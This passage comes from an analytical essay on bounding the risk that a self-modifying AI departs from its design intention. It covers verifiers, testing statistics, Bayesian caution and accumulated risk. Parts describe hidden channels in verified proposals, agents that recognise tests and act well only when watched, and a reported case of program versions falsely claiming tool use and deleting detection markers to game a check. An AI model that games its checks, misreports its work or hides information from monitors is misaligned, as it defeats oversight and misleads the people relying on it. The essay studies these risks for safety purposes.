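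An AI system might also hide something harmful in a proposal that passes every check. Ammann suggests requiring the system to prove that its proposal is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then influence the world only by choosing whether to give that answer, which is one bit of information. But few practical tasks have only one solution. If 1,024 schedules would satisfy the warehouse's specification, the choice among them can carry 10 bits. Ammann would therefore allow a weaker version that only limits how much information the choice can carry. One reader of her post noted that the system might also convey information through the time or energy it takes to answer, the same sort of side channels that defeated provably secure encryption.

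Ammann says the approach suits fields that people understand scientifically, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she does not think it could make a chatbot safe. She says it is for AI systems that are too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by calculation alone. It aims to contain such a system while people get useful work from it, without trying to shape the system's goals.

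Those limits matter for Hibbard's problem. The assumption about new physics removes his worry about unsettled laws by excluding the agents that could exploit them. Containment can reduce the harm from a violation but does not make one less likely. If the planner behind the verifier stopped trying to follow the town's wishes and the verifier blocked every dangerous order, the warehouse would be safe, but the planner would still have violated its design intention. Fetzer's argument also applies to the verifier, which is itself a machine in the world, although people can keep it much simpler than the system it guards.

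### What became of the British programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. ARIA set out the programme's ambitious founding beliefs in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024). It said that testing would not be reliable enough for AI that can exploit situations beyond human experience. It also predicted that people would eventually build models that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions of human flourishing, and that people could still inspect these models.

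The programme has since moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote that he had stopped plans for a dedicated team to develop the machine learning because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million went towards tools for modelling and proof instead. ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

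Existing projects on physical systems continued to their planned end. One of them concerns a larger version of the warehouse problem. For this project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of what they do, and is now testing applications with companies.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the programme's new aims in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying gatekeeper. She now considers timely international agreement less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and other designs in large quantities. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have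 to examine carefully. Muehlhauser and Jilk had made a similar point in their criticisms of certainty.

When ARIA reorganised its portfolio in August 2026, Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area for which Dalrymple (2023) had written the founding document, became part of a wider area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says that the original area's remit continues in full and that the change affected no active funding. The move therefore altered the programme less than the earlier decisions to drop its own machine learning and the second round of physical projects.

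As of December 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and its procurement plans list a further £10 million for a rolling call that Safeguarded AI shares with another programme. The terms of the call address the gap between model and world. ARIA asks teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and to state the assumptions and the kinds of attacker that the proofs cover. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team then attacks each system.

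An earlier American military programme, HACMS, is a good precedent for this. Its verified components, such as an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. A model can also come closer to the thing it describes in software than in any other field, because a proof can refer to the exact code that the computer will run. Some of the new work aims to contain AI agents. Even if it succeeds, only the container will be verified, and judging what the agent inside turns into will still require other kinds of evidence.

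## Estimating the probability of a violation

Hibbard proposes estimating and minimising the probability of a violation, and describes a procedure for deciding when an agent is ready to act and a way of testing it beforehand. Both produce evidence about the agent, but turning that evidence into a probability takes further work.

### Three stages and a threshold

In the first stage, an agent watches the world and learns a model of it without acting. To show the agent what its actions might lead to, many other AI agents act in its place while it observes the results. Hibbard calls them surrogates, and assumes that they are safe, have human-level abilities and work independently of one another. At the warehouse, surrogates would place the orders and talk to the residents while the learning agent kept a record. The model it learns supplies the simulated people whose scores make up the utility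 function.

The self-modelling agent takes over once the estimated errors in the environment model, the utility function and the agent's other calculations all fall below a threshold set in advance. In the second stage, its training period, the designers force changes and damage on it, and in the third stage it chooses its own actions.

The program also uses thresholds when it checks new hardware or faster code. For example, if the warehouse machine can't prove that a faster routine gives the same results as the old one, it can compare the two on sample inputs. Hibbard makes these checks optional so that the agent has no motive to remove them.

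The surrogates are a weak point, because a project that can start with many safe AI agents of human-level ability has already solved much of the problem. At the least, its designers must first estimate how likely the surrogates are to be safe.

### Simulating the futures an agent would choose

Before releasing an agent, Hibbard would run it in a simulated world built from the first-stage model. The simulation runs to a fixed end date, and designers repeat it many times because it involves chance. They then explore the recorded futures with a tool like Google Earth that can also move through time, and calculate statistics about people's wealth, health and intelligence.

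Hibbard wants designers to see which futures the agent would try to bring about, though he doesn't expect accurate forecasts. If the warehouse machine keeps driving every other shop in the simulated town out of business, its designers learn something about its utility function, even if the real shops would have survived. He would run such tests even on an agent that came with a proof, just as engineers test processors whose designs they have proved correct.

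The simulation can't reveal a violation caused by something the model leaves out. For example, if the model doesn't include a leaking roof, the server room will stay dry in every test, and the machine will pass even if a real leak would cause a violation.

### What exactly to estimate

Hibbard doesn't specify the event whose probability designers should estimate, the period it covers, or whose probability it is.

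Small errors in the machine's model don't guarantee a small chance of violation. A model that is right about 99.9 per cent of days may be wrong about every day with a fire, and a machine that locks the doors during a fire has violated its design intention. A much larger error about the weather might do no harm. Designers therefore need to define the violation, for example as "the machine changes in a way that makes it stop serving the residents' wishes". They also need to specify a period, since a probability of 1 in 10,000 is reassuring if it covers ten years but not if it covers one day.

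The machine, its designers or an inspector could estimate the probability of a violation. If the machine estimates its errors using its own model, a mistake in the model can also distort the estimate. An inspector could instead withhold some residents' judgments from the machine and check how well it predicts them. This test would be fairer, but it would cover only judgments that residents can give today, while the machine must also predict how they would judge futures nobody has seen.

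### A proof as part of the estimate

A proof that the probability of a violation is below one in a billion is still useful, but the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the total probability into two parts:

P(violation) = P(violation if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(violation if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

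Suppose the argument puts the probability of a violation at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of a violation if it is. The total probability of a violation is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁵. This is ten thousand times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Lowering the argument's figure to 10⁻¹² would make almost no difference, while halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve the risk.

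Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. The argument is sound with probability P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. With values of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.99, the chance of a flaw is 2.1 per cent. A proof checker can bring P(C) close to 1, which lowers the chance of a flaw to about 1.1 per cent. The remaining risk lies in the theory and the model, so further checking of the same proof can't reduce it.

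Retractions give rough evidence of how often arguments fail. One statistical analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, needed about 30 steps to show that the risk of one type of disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have had a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

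The argument that the collider was safe did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but anyone who studies the question must live on a planet that has survived, however high the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument five years after the collider started running. They put the risk even lower, below 10⁻¹² a year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

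The hardest term to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. This chance may be much higher than 1 in 100 for an agent that can find and exploit its designers' errors. If it is one half, the total in the example rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a possible flaw could equally mean that the risk is lower than estimated. They answer that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper, whose main example revises an estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that this revision is wrong, the estimate should still rise to about 10⁻⁷.

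If a second, independent argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the probability that both arguments are flawed is 10⁻⁵, and the total in the first example falls to about 10⁻⁷. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it produced would decay, and also that if stable black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

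But independence is hard to achieve. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. When the experimenters ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. At the warehouse, oil on the floor could invalidate the arguments for both the planner and its backup if those arguments rely on the same braking distance.

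### How much a clean test shows

Designers could also estimate the probability of a violation directly by running many trials. If each trial has a probability p of ending in a violation, the chance that n independent trials all end without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, and smaller when p is higher, so n trials without a violation give an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence.

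For the warehouse machine, 300 trials without a violation support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the probability of a violation, and 300,000 support a limit of 10⁻⁵. If the probability is for a violation within ten years, each trial has to cover ten years, so the 10⁻⁵ limit requires 3 million years of simulated operation.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to reveal a failure in systems such as flight controls. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, for engineers testing a single copy. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years for the first failure.

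Fixing errors as they are found doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have reached the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last error alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers tend to find the errors that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. In some large systems, about a third of the errors each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new error that is worse than the old one. An agent that upgrades itself runs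 the same risk, so the previous version's record of no violations may be weak evidence about the new version.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate the probability that a system will keep running without failure, as judged by someone who starts with no useful information about its failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent. Testers would need to observe a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

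Systems that make few decisions are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, and testing one input takes a tenth of a second, engineers could expect to test it to the same standard in 16 days. This may not help with the warehouse machine, even if it considers an upgrade only once a month, because testers also have to know whether each answer was right, and it may take years to discover whether an upgrade has violated the design intention.

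### When conditions change

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, want to make statistical testing the basis of safety proofs for robots, self-driving cars and similar systems. Let s be a scenario, meaning a sequence of events, and let f(s) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. A traditional proof has to show that f(s) = 0 for every scenario. He and colleagues ask only for a proof that

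E[f(s)] < θ,

where the average is over the scenarios the system will meet, weighted by how likely they are. When all unsafe scenarios count equally, this average is the failure rate. Engineers would first prove the bound for a threshold θ that they can achieve, then improve the system and lower θ. The 3/n bound is the simplest proof of this kind.

Others have tried to prove upper limits on the probability of a violation using simplified models of the environment. One method defines a set of safe states that the system is very unlikely to leave. He et al. object that this treats every state outside the set as unsafe, so the proved limit can be too high to be useful. They prefer to sample scenarios directly.

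Rare events make direct sampling inefficient. If the warehouse has a fire on one day in 10,000, a test of 3,000 random days has only a 26 per cent chance of including one. Designers can simulate fires instead. If the machine commits no violations in 300 simulated fires, its chance of a violation in a fire is below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so fires contribute less than one violation in a million days. This works if the designers know how often fires happen and have simulated realistic ones, but it doesn't cover dangers they haven't thought of.

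A more fundamental problem is that the tested scenarios may not resemble those the machine will meet. Last year's orders may differ from next year's, especially once suppliers have adapted to the machine. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always depends on where people use it, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another.

One cautious approach is to estimate the probability that an assumption holds and count every case in which it fails as a failure of the system. If there is a 2 per cent chance that conditions will change in a way the tests didn't cover, the upper limit on the probability of a violation can't be lower than 2 per cent, however many tests the machine passes. This is the decomposition formula with the chance of a violation after a flaw set to 1. The rule is harsh, but it prevents designers from offsetting a doubtful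 assumption with more tests of the same kind.

### Confidence that comes from understanding the design

Large passenger aircraft are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in about a billion hours, and their safety record suggests that manufacturers achieve this. Manufacturers can't have shown it by testing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers instead build an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to smaller claims and finally to evidence. They identify what could go wrong, change the design to prevent it, and check the program against its specification.

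This gives them prior confidence that the system has no faults, so a clean test supports a stronger conclusion. Suppose designers are 95 per cent confident that the warehouse machine has no fault that could ever cause a violation. If it then runs for n hours without a violation, the chance of one in the next 10n hours is below 4 per cent, whatever the failure rate in the other 5 per cent of cases. For the next n hours, it is below 1.3 per cent. Most of this assurance comes from the prior confidence, since the chance of a violation would be at most 5 per cent even without a test. Showing that the risk is much smaller would require much greater prior confidence or far more testing.

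Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with gradual deployment. Ten thousand hours of clean testing might support the first 100,000 hours of use, while only a few copies are running. A clean first year then supports a longer period with more copies. They concede that the first users face a greater risk than later ones, but consider this acceptable if the initial risk is low enough.

Gradual deployment suits the warehouse machine only if the machine changes slowly and people can recover from its first failure. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers need to address software updates separately, because each update weakens the assumption that the future will resemble the past. A machine that upgrades itself every month keeps weakening it. Bloomfield and Rushby also don't think that learning from failures applies directly where the harm would be irreversible.

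A good record with earlier machines is limited evidence about the next one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no information and sees a design method succeed n times out of n should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successful machines, that probability is 90 per cent. The estimate also assumes that the ninth machine is similar to the first eight, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

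Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary understanding isn't yet feasible for systems built by machine learning, because nobody can examine the workings of a learned component in enough detail. They therefore recommend placing such components behind simpler guards that engineers can understand. Like the verifier in guaranteed safe AI (a framework Bloomfield and Rushby regard as speculative), these guards limit the harm an agent can do but don't make a violation less likely.

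### Listening to the most worried plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to limit the risk of an action without knowing how the world works. Suppose there are several theories of the world and one is right, but we don't know which. Most of them might rate an action safe when the right one rates it too dangerous. Blocking an action whenever any theory rates it too dangerous would never underestimate the risk, but it would block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude theories that fit the evidence badly.

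The system uses the evidence to update each theory's prior to a posterior probability, then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is, at every time and for every action, no greater than the highest probability given by any theory the system has kept.

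The proof has two steps:

1. If the true theory generates the data, the quantity 1/(posterior of the true theory) doesn't increase on average over time. A positive quantity of this kind has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.
2. In that case, the true theory's posterior is always greater than α. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always passes the test for being kept. The highest estimate among the kept theories must be at least as high as the true theory's own.

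Suppose the warehouse machine has three theories about a new planner, and "harm" means a violation.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a violation | Kept at α = 0.05 | Kept at α = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works like earlier planners | 0.90 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| It misreads some instructions | 0.09 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| Somebody has tampered with it | 0.01 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Highest estimate kept | | | 0.02 | 0.5 |

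Averaging over the theories gives a violation probability of 0.0077, so a machine with a limit of 5 per cent would install the planner. It would also install it at α = 0.05. But if the true theory had a prior of 0.1 and the designers want the guarantee to hold with 95 per cent probability, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. At α = 0.004, the third theory prevents the installation.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data drawn independently from a fixed source. After enough observations, the system can use the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, and the true risk will be no higher than that theory's estimate. In the example, this would be the tampering theory, with its estimate of 0.5. The designers can't tell from the theorem when they have enough observations, and a machine that changes its surroundings doesn't receive independent data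 from a fixed source.

They tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determined which features paid, giving 1,024 possibilities. The player learned from each payout. If a payout exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the game ended, so earning money conflicted with staying safe. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

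With α close to 0, the cautious rule rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but also few rewards. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like averaging over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. Even here, with 1,024 equally likely rules, the proof's 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is low enough that the cautious rule would reject almost every lever.

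### How much the prior matters

In the gambling experiment, the true theory had a prior of about 1 in 1,000. For an agent in the real world, the true theory may not be among those the agent considers, in which case the main theorem doesn't apply. If the agent used AIXI's prior and the true theory took 1,000 bits to write down, α would have to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Theories with extremely small posteriors could then block an action, and the agent might never do anything. Bengio and colleagues recognise excessive caution as an open problem, and hope to find bounds that need only partial theories.

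They also leave open how the system would get data about harm. A theory that predicts when harm happens and one that predicts when somebody records it fit the evidence equally well until the recording fails. If α is small enough, the system will probably keep both theories. It can then avoid even a first act of tampering with the record, if the theory about real harm classifies tampering as harmful.

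Hibbard calls priors arbitrary, which seems to undermine his own proposal. Two warehouse machines with the same record can get risk estimates of 1 in 42 and 1 in 1,764, depending on the prior. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the choice of prior usually matters less than this example suggests. They say Bayesian and traditional methods generally agree to within a factor of ten unless someone starts with very strong beliefs.

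This reply works best for moderate risks. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. For very small risks, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so the prior needs its own evidence. Designers can at least publish the priors they used, try others that fit what is known, and act on the highest resulting risk, which would be 1 in 42 for the two warehouse machines.

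### An agent that recognises a test

Estimates from tests also assume that an agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Hibbard notes that the model used to build the simulation may include the fact that people test AI agents in simulations. An agent that cared about the real world might then try to influence the testers. He therefore proposes defining the tested agent's utility function only in terms of the simulated world. Such an agent gains nothing from events outside the simulation, so it has no reason to behave well just to be released.

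The agent might still offer to serve a tester in the real world if the tester altered the simulation in its favour. To prevent this, nobody looks at the results until the simulation has ended, when it is too late to help the agent. Hibbard worries that testers may be tempted to release an agent for their own benefit even without an offer, so he wants the results to be public.

His answer removes one motive for deception, but it also means that the tested agent differs from the one that will run the warehouse. The deployed agent has to care about the real warehouse, and the tests leave out the situations in which this would change its behaviour. The answer also assumes that the agent maximises the function its designers wrote. If it has learned to pursue something else, changing that function may not remove its motive to deceive.

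Suppose the machine behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 90 per cent of them. After 3,000 clean tests, only the roughly 300 it didn't recognise are informative, so the 3/n bound is about 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. If the machine recognises every test, the results give no bound.

Designers who don't know which case they are in have to include that uncertainty in the estimate. If they think there is a 5 per cent chance that the machine recognises every test, and a 20 per cent chance that such a machine would commit a violation after its release, this possibility contributes 1 percentage point to the estimate. More clean tests can't reduce that contribution and may slightly increase it, because a machine that hides its faults is certain to pass.

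## Keeping the probability low over many changes

An agent that keeps changing itself risks a violation each time. Suppose every change has the same per-step failure probability p, meaning the chance that it causes a violation when none has happened before. The probability of at least one violation in n changes is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the warehouse machine installs an upgrade every month for ten years, and each upgrade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one violation over all 120 upgrades is about 11 per cent. If each upgrade has a 1 in 100 chance, it is about 70 per cent.

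A machine that rewrote part of its program 30 times a second would make about a billion changes in a year. If each change had a probability p = 10⁻⁹ of violating the design intention, the chance of at least one violation over a billion changes would be 63 per cent. To keep that chance at 1 per cent, designers would need p to be near 10⁻¹¹. By the 3/n bound, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 × 10¹¹ trials without a violation, or 300 for every change the machine would make that year.

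### Risks that repeat and risks that changes share

The total risk also depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose designers estimate a 1 per cent chance that the first upgrade causes a violation. If every later upgrade carries an independent 1 per cent chance, the total risk after 120 upgrades is 70 per cent. But the 1 per cent might instead be the chance that the machine's checking program is so badly broken that the first upgrade is certain to cause a violation. In that case, a machine that passes the first upgrade has a sound checker, so the total risk, as estimated at the start, is still 1 per cent over a billion upgrades. This second kind of risk is shared because all the upgrades depend on the same checker.

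Yudkowsky's main argument for proof is that it can keep risk from accumulating over many self-modifications. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he wrote that he wanted each self-modification to add no significant independent risk of catastrophe, and that he was not looking for absolute safety. If an agent proves every change safe from the same axioms, and the axioms are true, the billionth change is as safe as the first. If an axiom is false, all the proofs may be worthless, but the designers take that risk only once. Testing a new version on a sample of problems leaves some chance of error each time. He therefore considered it unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the agent's goals.

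This is a good argument about errors in reasoning, but some false axioms create a risk that recurs with each change to the agent. For example, "memory never changes by itself" is occasionally false. If, at each change, a memory fault has a 10⁻¹² chance of making the proof checker accept a bad proof, the total risk over a billion changes is about 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky expected such faults to matter little, at least at first, because chips behave so predictably.

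### How quickly the risk has to fall

A commenter on the post replied that the risk at each change doesn't have to be tiny, as long as it falls quickly enough. Risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to about 0.011. The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the risks, so it stays below 2 per cent however many changes follow.

Another commenter asked why the risks would fall like this, and doubted that the machine would get enough outside help or time. The first commenter expected stability to increase by default, and compared the machine to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time before it began to grow fairly reliably. The comparison is weak because an economy can recover from a bad year, but an agent that has lost its design intention may not recover.

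The risk of each change also has to fall fast enough to keep the total risk low. If the kth change has a risk of 1 per cent divided by k, the total over a billion changes is about 19 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the changes continue. If the risk is 1 per cent divided by k², the total never exceeds 1.7 per cent.

If designers know only that k changes have gone well, the estimated risk of the next one is 1/(k + 1), by the formula from Littlewood and Strigini. This estimate falls at the slower of the two rates, which is too slow to keep the total risk low over many changes. Designers therefore need another reason to think that later changes are safer, such as better checks.

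### A measure of risk that never rises in expectation

Another suggestion in the discussion was to use a supermartingale. This is a quantity that varies over time, but whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value. Let X_t measure the machine's risk at step t on a scale from 0 to 1, and let it jump to 1 and stay there if a violation happens. The condition is

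E[X_{t+1} | everything up to step t] ≤ X_t.

If it holds at every step, the probability that the machine ever commits a violation is at most X₀, the value at the start. The proof is short:

1. Applying the condition repeatedly gives E[X_t] ≤ X₀ for every t.
2. X_t equals 1 if a violation has happened by step t, and it is never negative. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of a violation by step t.
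3. So the probability of a violation by step t is at most X₀. This is true for every t, so it is true for the machine's whole life.

Suppose the warehouse machine's measure is 0.01, and it is considering an upgrade with a 0.002 chance of causing a violation. If the upgrade succeeds, the measure must drop to a value x that satisfies 0.002 × 1 + 0.998 × x ≤ 0.01, so x can be at most about 0.008. The machine may therefore take the risk only if a successful upgrade would leave it with less future risk than before.

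The commenter who explained the idea in detail objected, largely correctly, that it mostly restates the problem. For any agent, the true probability of an eventual violation, given what has happened so far, meets the condition, because today's probability is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. A suitable X therefore always exists, but its starting value is the number the designers wanted to know, so they need a version they can calculate.

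The commenter who had proposed the method answered that a restatement can suggest new approaches. Designers could, for example, let an agent take a risk only when it expects to learn enough to reduce its later risks by at least as much. Another participant argued that statistical tests could not supply the numbers the method needs, because a test's guarantee fails whenever circumstances change. In response, someone pointed out that some tests do not need independent data from a fixed source. Those tests need other assumptions, however, and a machine that changes itself and its surroundings may break those too.

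### Hibbard's measures

Hibbard proposes several ways to make his self-modelling agent less likely to violate its design intention. They lower different kinds of risk, but he does not calculate how risk accumulates.

| Measure | Reason | Which risk it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| None of the agent's actions directly edit its program | The agent should develop within the structure of the program | The number of dangerous changes |
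| No part of the agent's definition conflicts with what the agent maximises | The agent would gain by deleting that part | Shared risk, because the motive would last through every change |
| The agent has tools for checking hardware and code, but need not use them | The tools help it predict which upgrades will go badly, while a compulsory check could conflict with what it maximises | Risk per change |
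| The program detects and corrects errors | It can then run reliably on imperfect hardware | Risk per change |
| Designers spend heavily on defence against tampering | Nobody is likely to prove that the agent is out of an attacker's reach | Risk per day, whether or not the agent changes |
| The agent gains resources and protects itself only when it chooses to | A built-in rule to grow could take resources from people, and built-in self-protection could treat people as threats | Shared risk |

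The checking tools work by affecting what the agent learns. The agent models its own values as a program, and shorter programs start with a higher probability. Hibbard builds the tools into the language the agent writes these programs in, so a program can use a tool with a short call. With a prior like AIXI's, replacing 100 bits of code with a 10-bit call multiplies the program's starting weight by 2⁹⁰.

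Suppose the warehouse machine has rented some unreliable computers, and its deliveries suffered. A model that calls the hardware check can explain those bad results. It will then predict bad results from other computers that fail the check, and the machine will avoid them without a rule requiring it to. This works only for kinds of fault that the machine has already encountered and survived.

The hardware check uses a pre-set threshold, and if the threshold never becomes stricter, the risk accumulates at the same rate. If the threshold allows a one in a million chance of error at each check, a billion checks would produce up to 1,000 errors on average. Few of these may lead to a violation, but the threshold would have to become stricter with each check to keep the total low.

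Error correction can greatly reduce the risk per change. If three computers each make a mistake with probability 10⁻⁶, and the machine accepts the majority answer, it goes wrong only when at least two of them fail together. If their faults are independent, the probability of this is about 3 × 10⁻¹². But if a roof leak has a 10⁻⁹ probability of reaching all three, this shared fault is more than 300 times as likely as two or more independent faults occurring together, and adding a fourth computer in the same room would hardly help.

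Hibbard also gives a speculative reason why some risks might fall with time. He thinks people's values may grow closer together as an AI system makes them better educated and less poor. The utility function would then distinguish more sharply between good and bad outcomes, and the agent would be less likely to do harm as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

Hibbard's proposal has eight parts, including the learned utility function, the filter, the random choices and the checking tools, and he admits that it is likely to contain errors. The formula for accumulated risk applies to parts as well as to changes. If each part independently had a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one such error would be 15 per cent, and every later version would share this risk.

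### Programs that test their changes

Some programs already rewrite themselves, using tests instead of the proofs that the Gödel machine requires. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built one that writes software and can edit its own code. It ran on a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the surrounding program, such as its file-editing tools and how it planned its work.

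The system keeps an archive of earlier versions. In each round, it picks a version, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That version studies its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues let the program find its own improvements. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real programming problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements carried over to problems the system had not trained on. The best version from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score.

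The tests were not designed to detect rare faults. The system first tested most versions on no more than 60 tasks. For a version that solves half of them, chance alone typically moves the score by 6 or 7 percentage points, so a fault that appears once in a thousand tasks would almost certainly go unnoticed. The system also deliberately keeps versions that do worse than their parents, because some lead to better ones later. Performance dipped twice along the line of versions that produced the best program. Such failures are acceptable in the isolated environment where Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment, because a bad version can do little damage and the system can return to an earlier one. A machine in charge of a real warehouse may not have that option.

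In another experiment, one version of the program cheated on its test. The language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it had not, for example that it had run some tests and they had all passed. Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to fix this. They inserted markers whenever the program really used a tool, then searched the model's own text for copies of these markers, which would reveal a false report. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the search found nothing. Another scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the false reports.

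Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the checking code from the program while it modified itself reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Once a version has disabled a test, its descendants can inherit the change, and passing that test any number of times is then no evidence that they lack the fault it was meant to detect.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for keeping the archive and choosing versions stay fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. That may help it improve faster, but an error in the procedure can then affect every later change.

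### A budget for errors

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control the total risk of bad changes. Designers choose a limit δ on the probability that the system ever adopts a change that is no improvement. The system then spends this budget over its tests. One way is to allow the kth test an error probability of

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With δ = 5 per cent, the first test has an error probability of at most 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. These limits never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests there are, so the chance of ever adopting such a change is at most 5 per cent. The risks fall as in the commenter's series, here because each test requires stronger evidence than the one before.

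The test works like a series of bets by a gambler who starts with $1. In each bet, the candidate and the present version handle the same case, and the gambler stakes half the money on the candidate doing better. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better on average, the money is a supermartingale, and its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. (Dividing the money by this target gives a quantity that starts at α and reaches 1 if the money reaches the target, so the earlier proof applies.) The system therefore adopts the candidate in the first test if the money reaches $40, for which ten wins in a row from the start are enough. The same run would need to be 19 wins long in the tenth test and 110 in the billionth.

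Real candidates do not win every comparison, so they need more of them, but the number still grows slowly from test to test. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test, about 236,000 comparisons in the first test, and about 1.3 million in the billionth, are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting an improvement of one percentage point.

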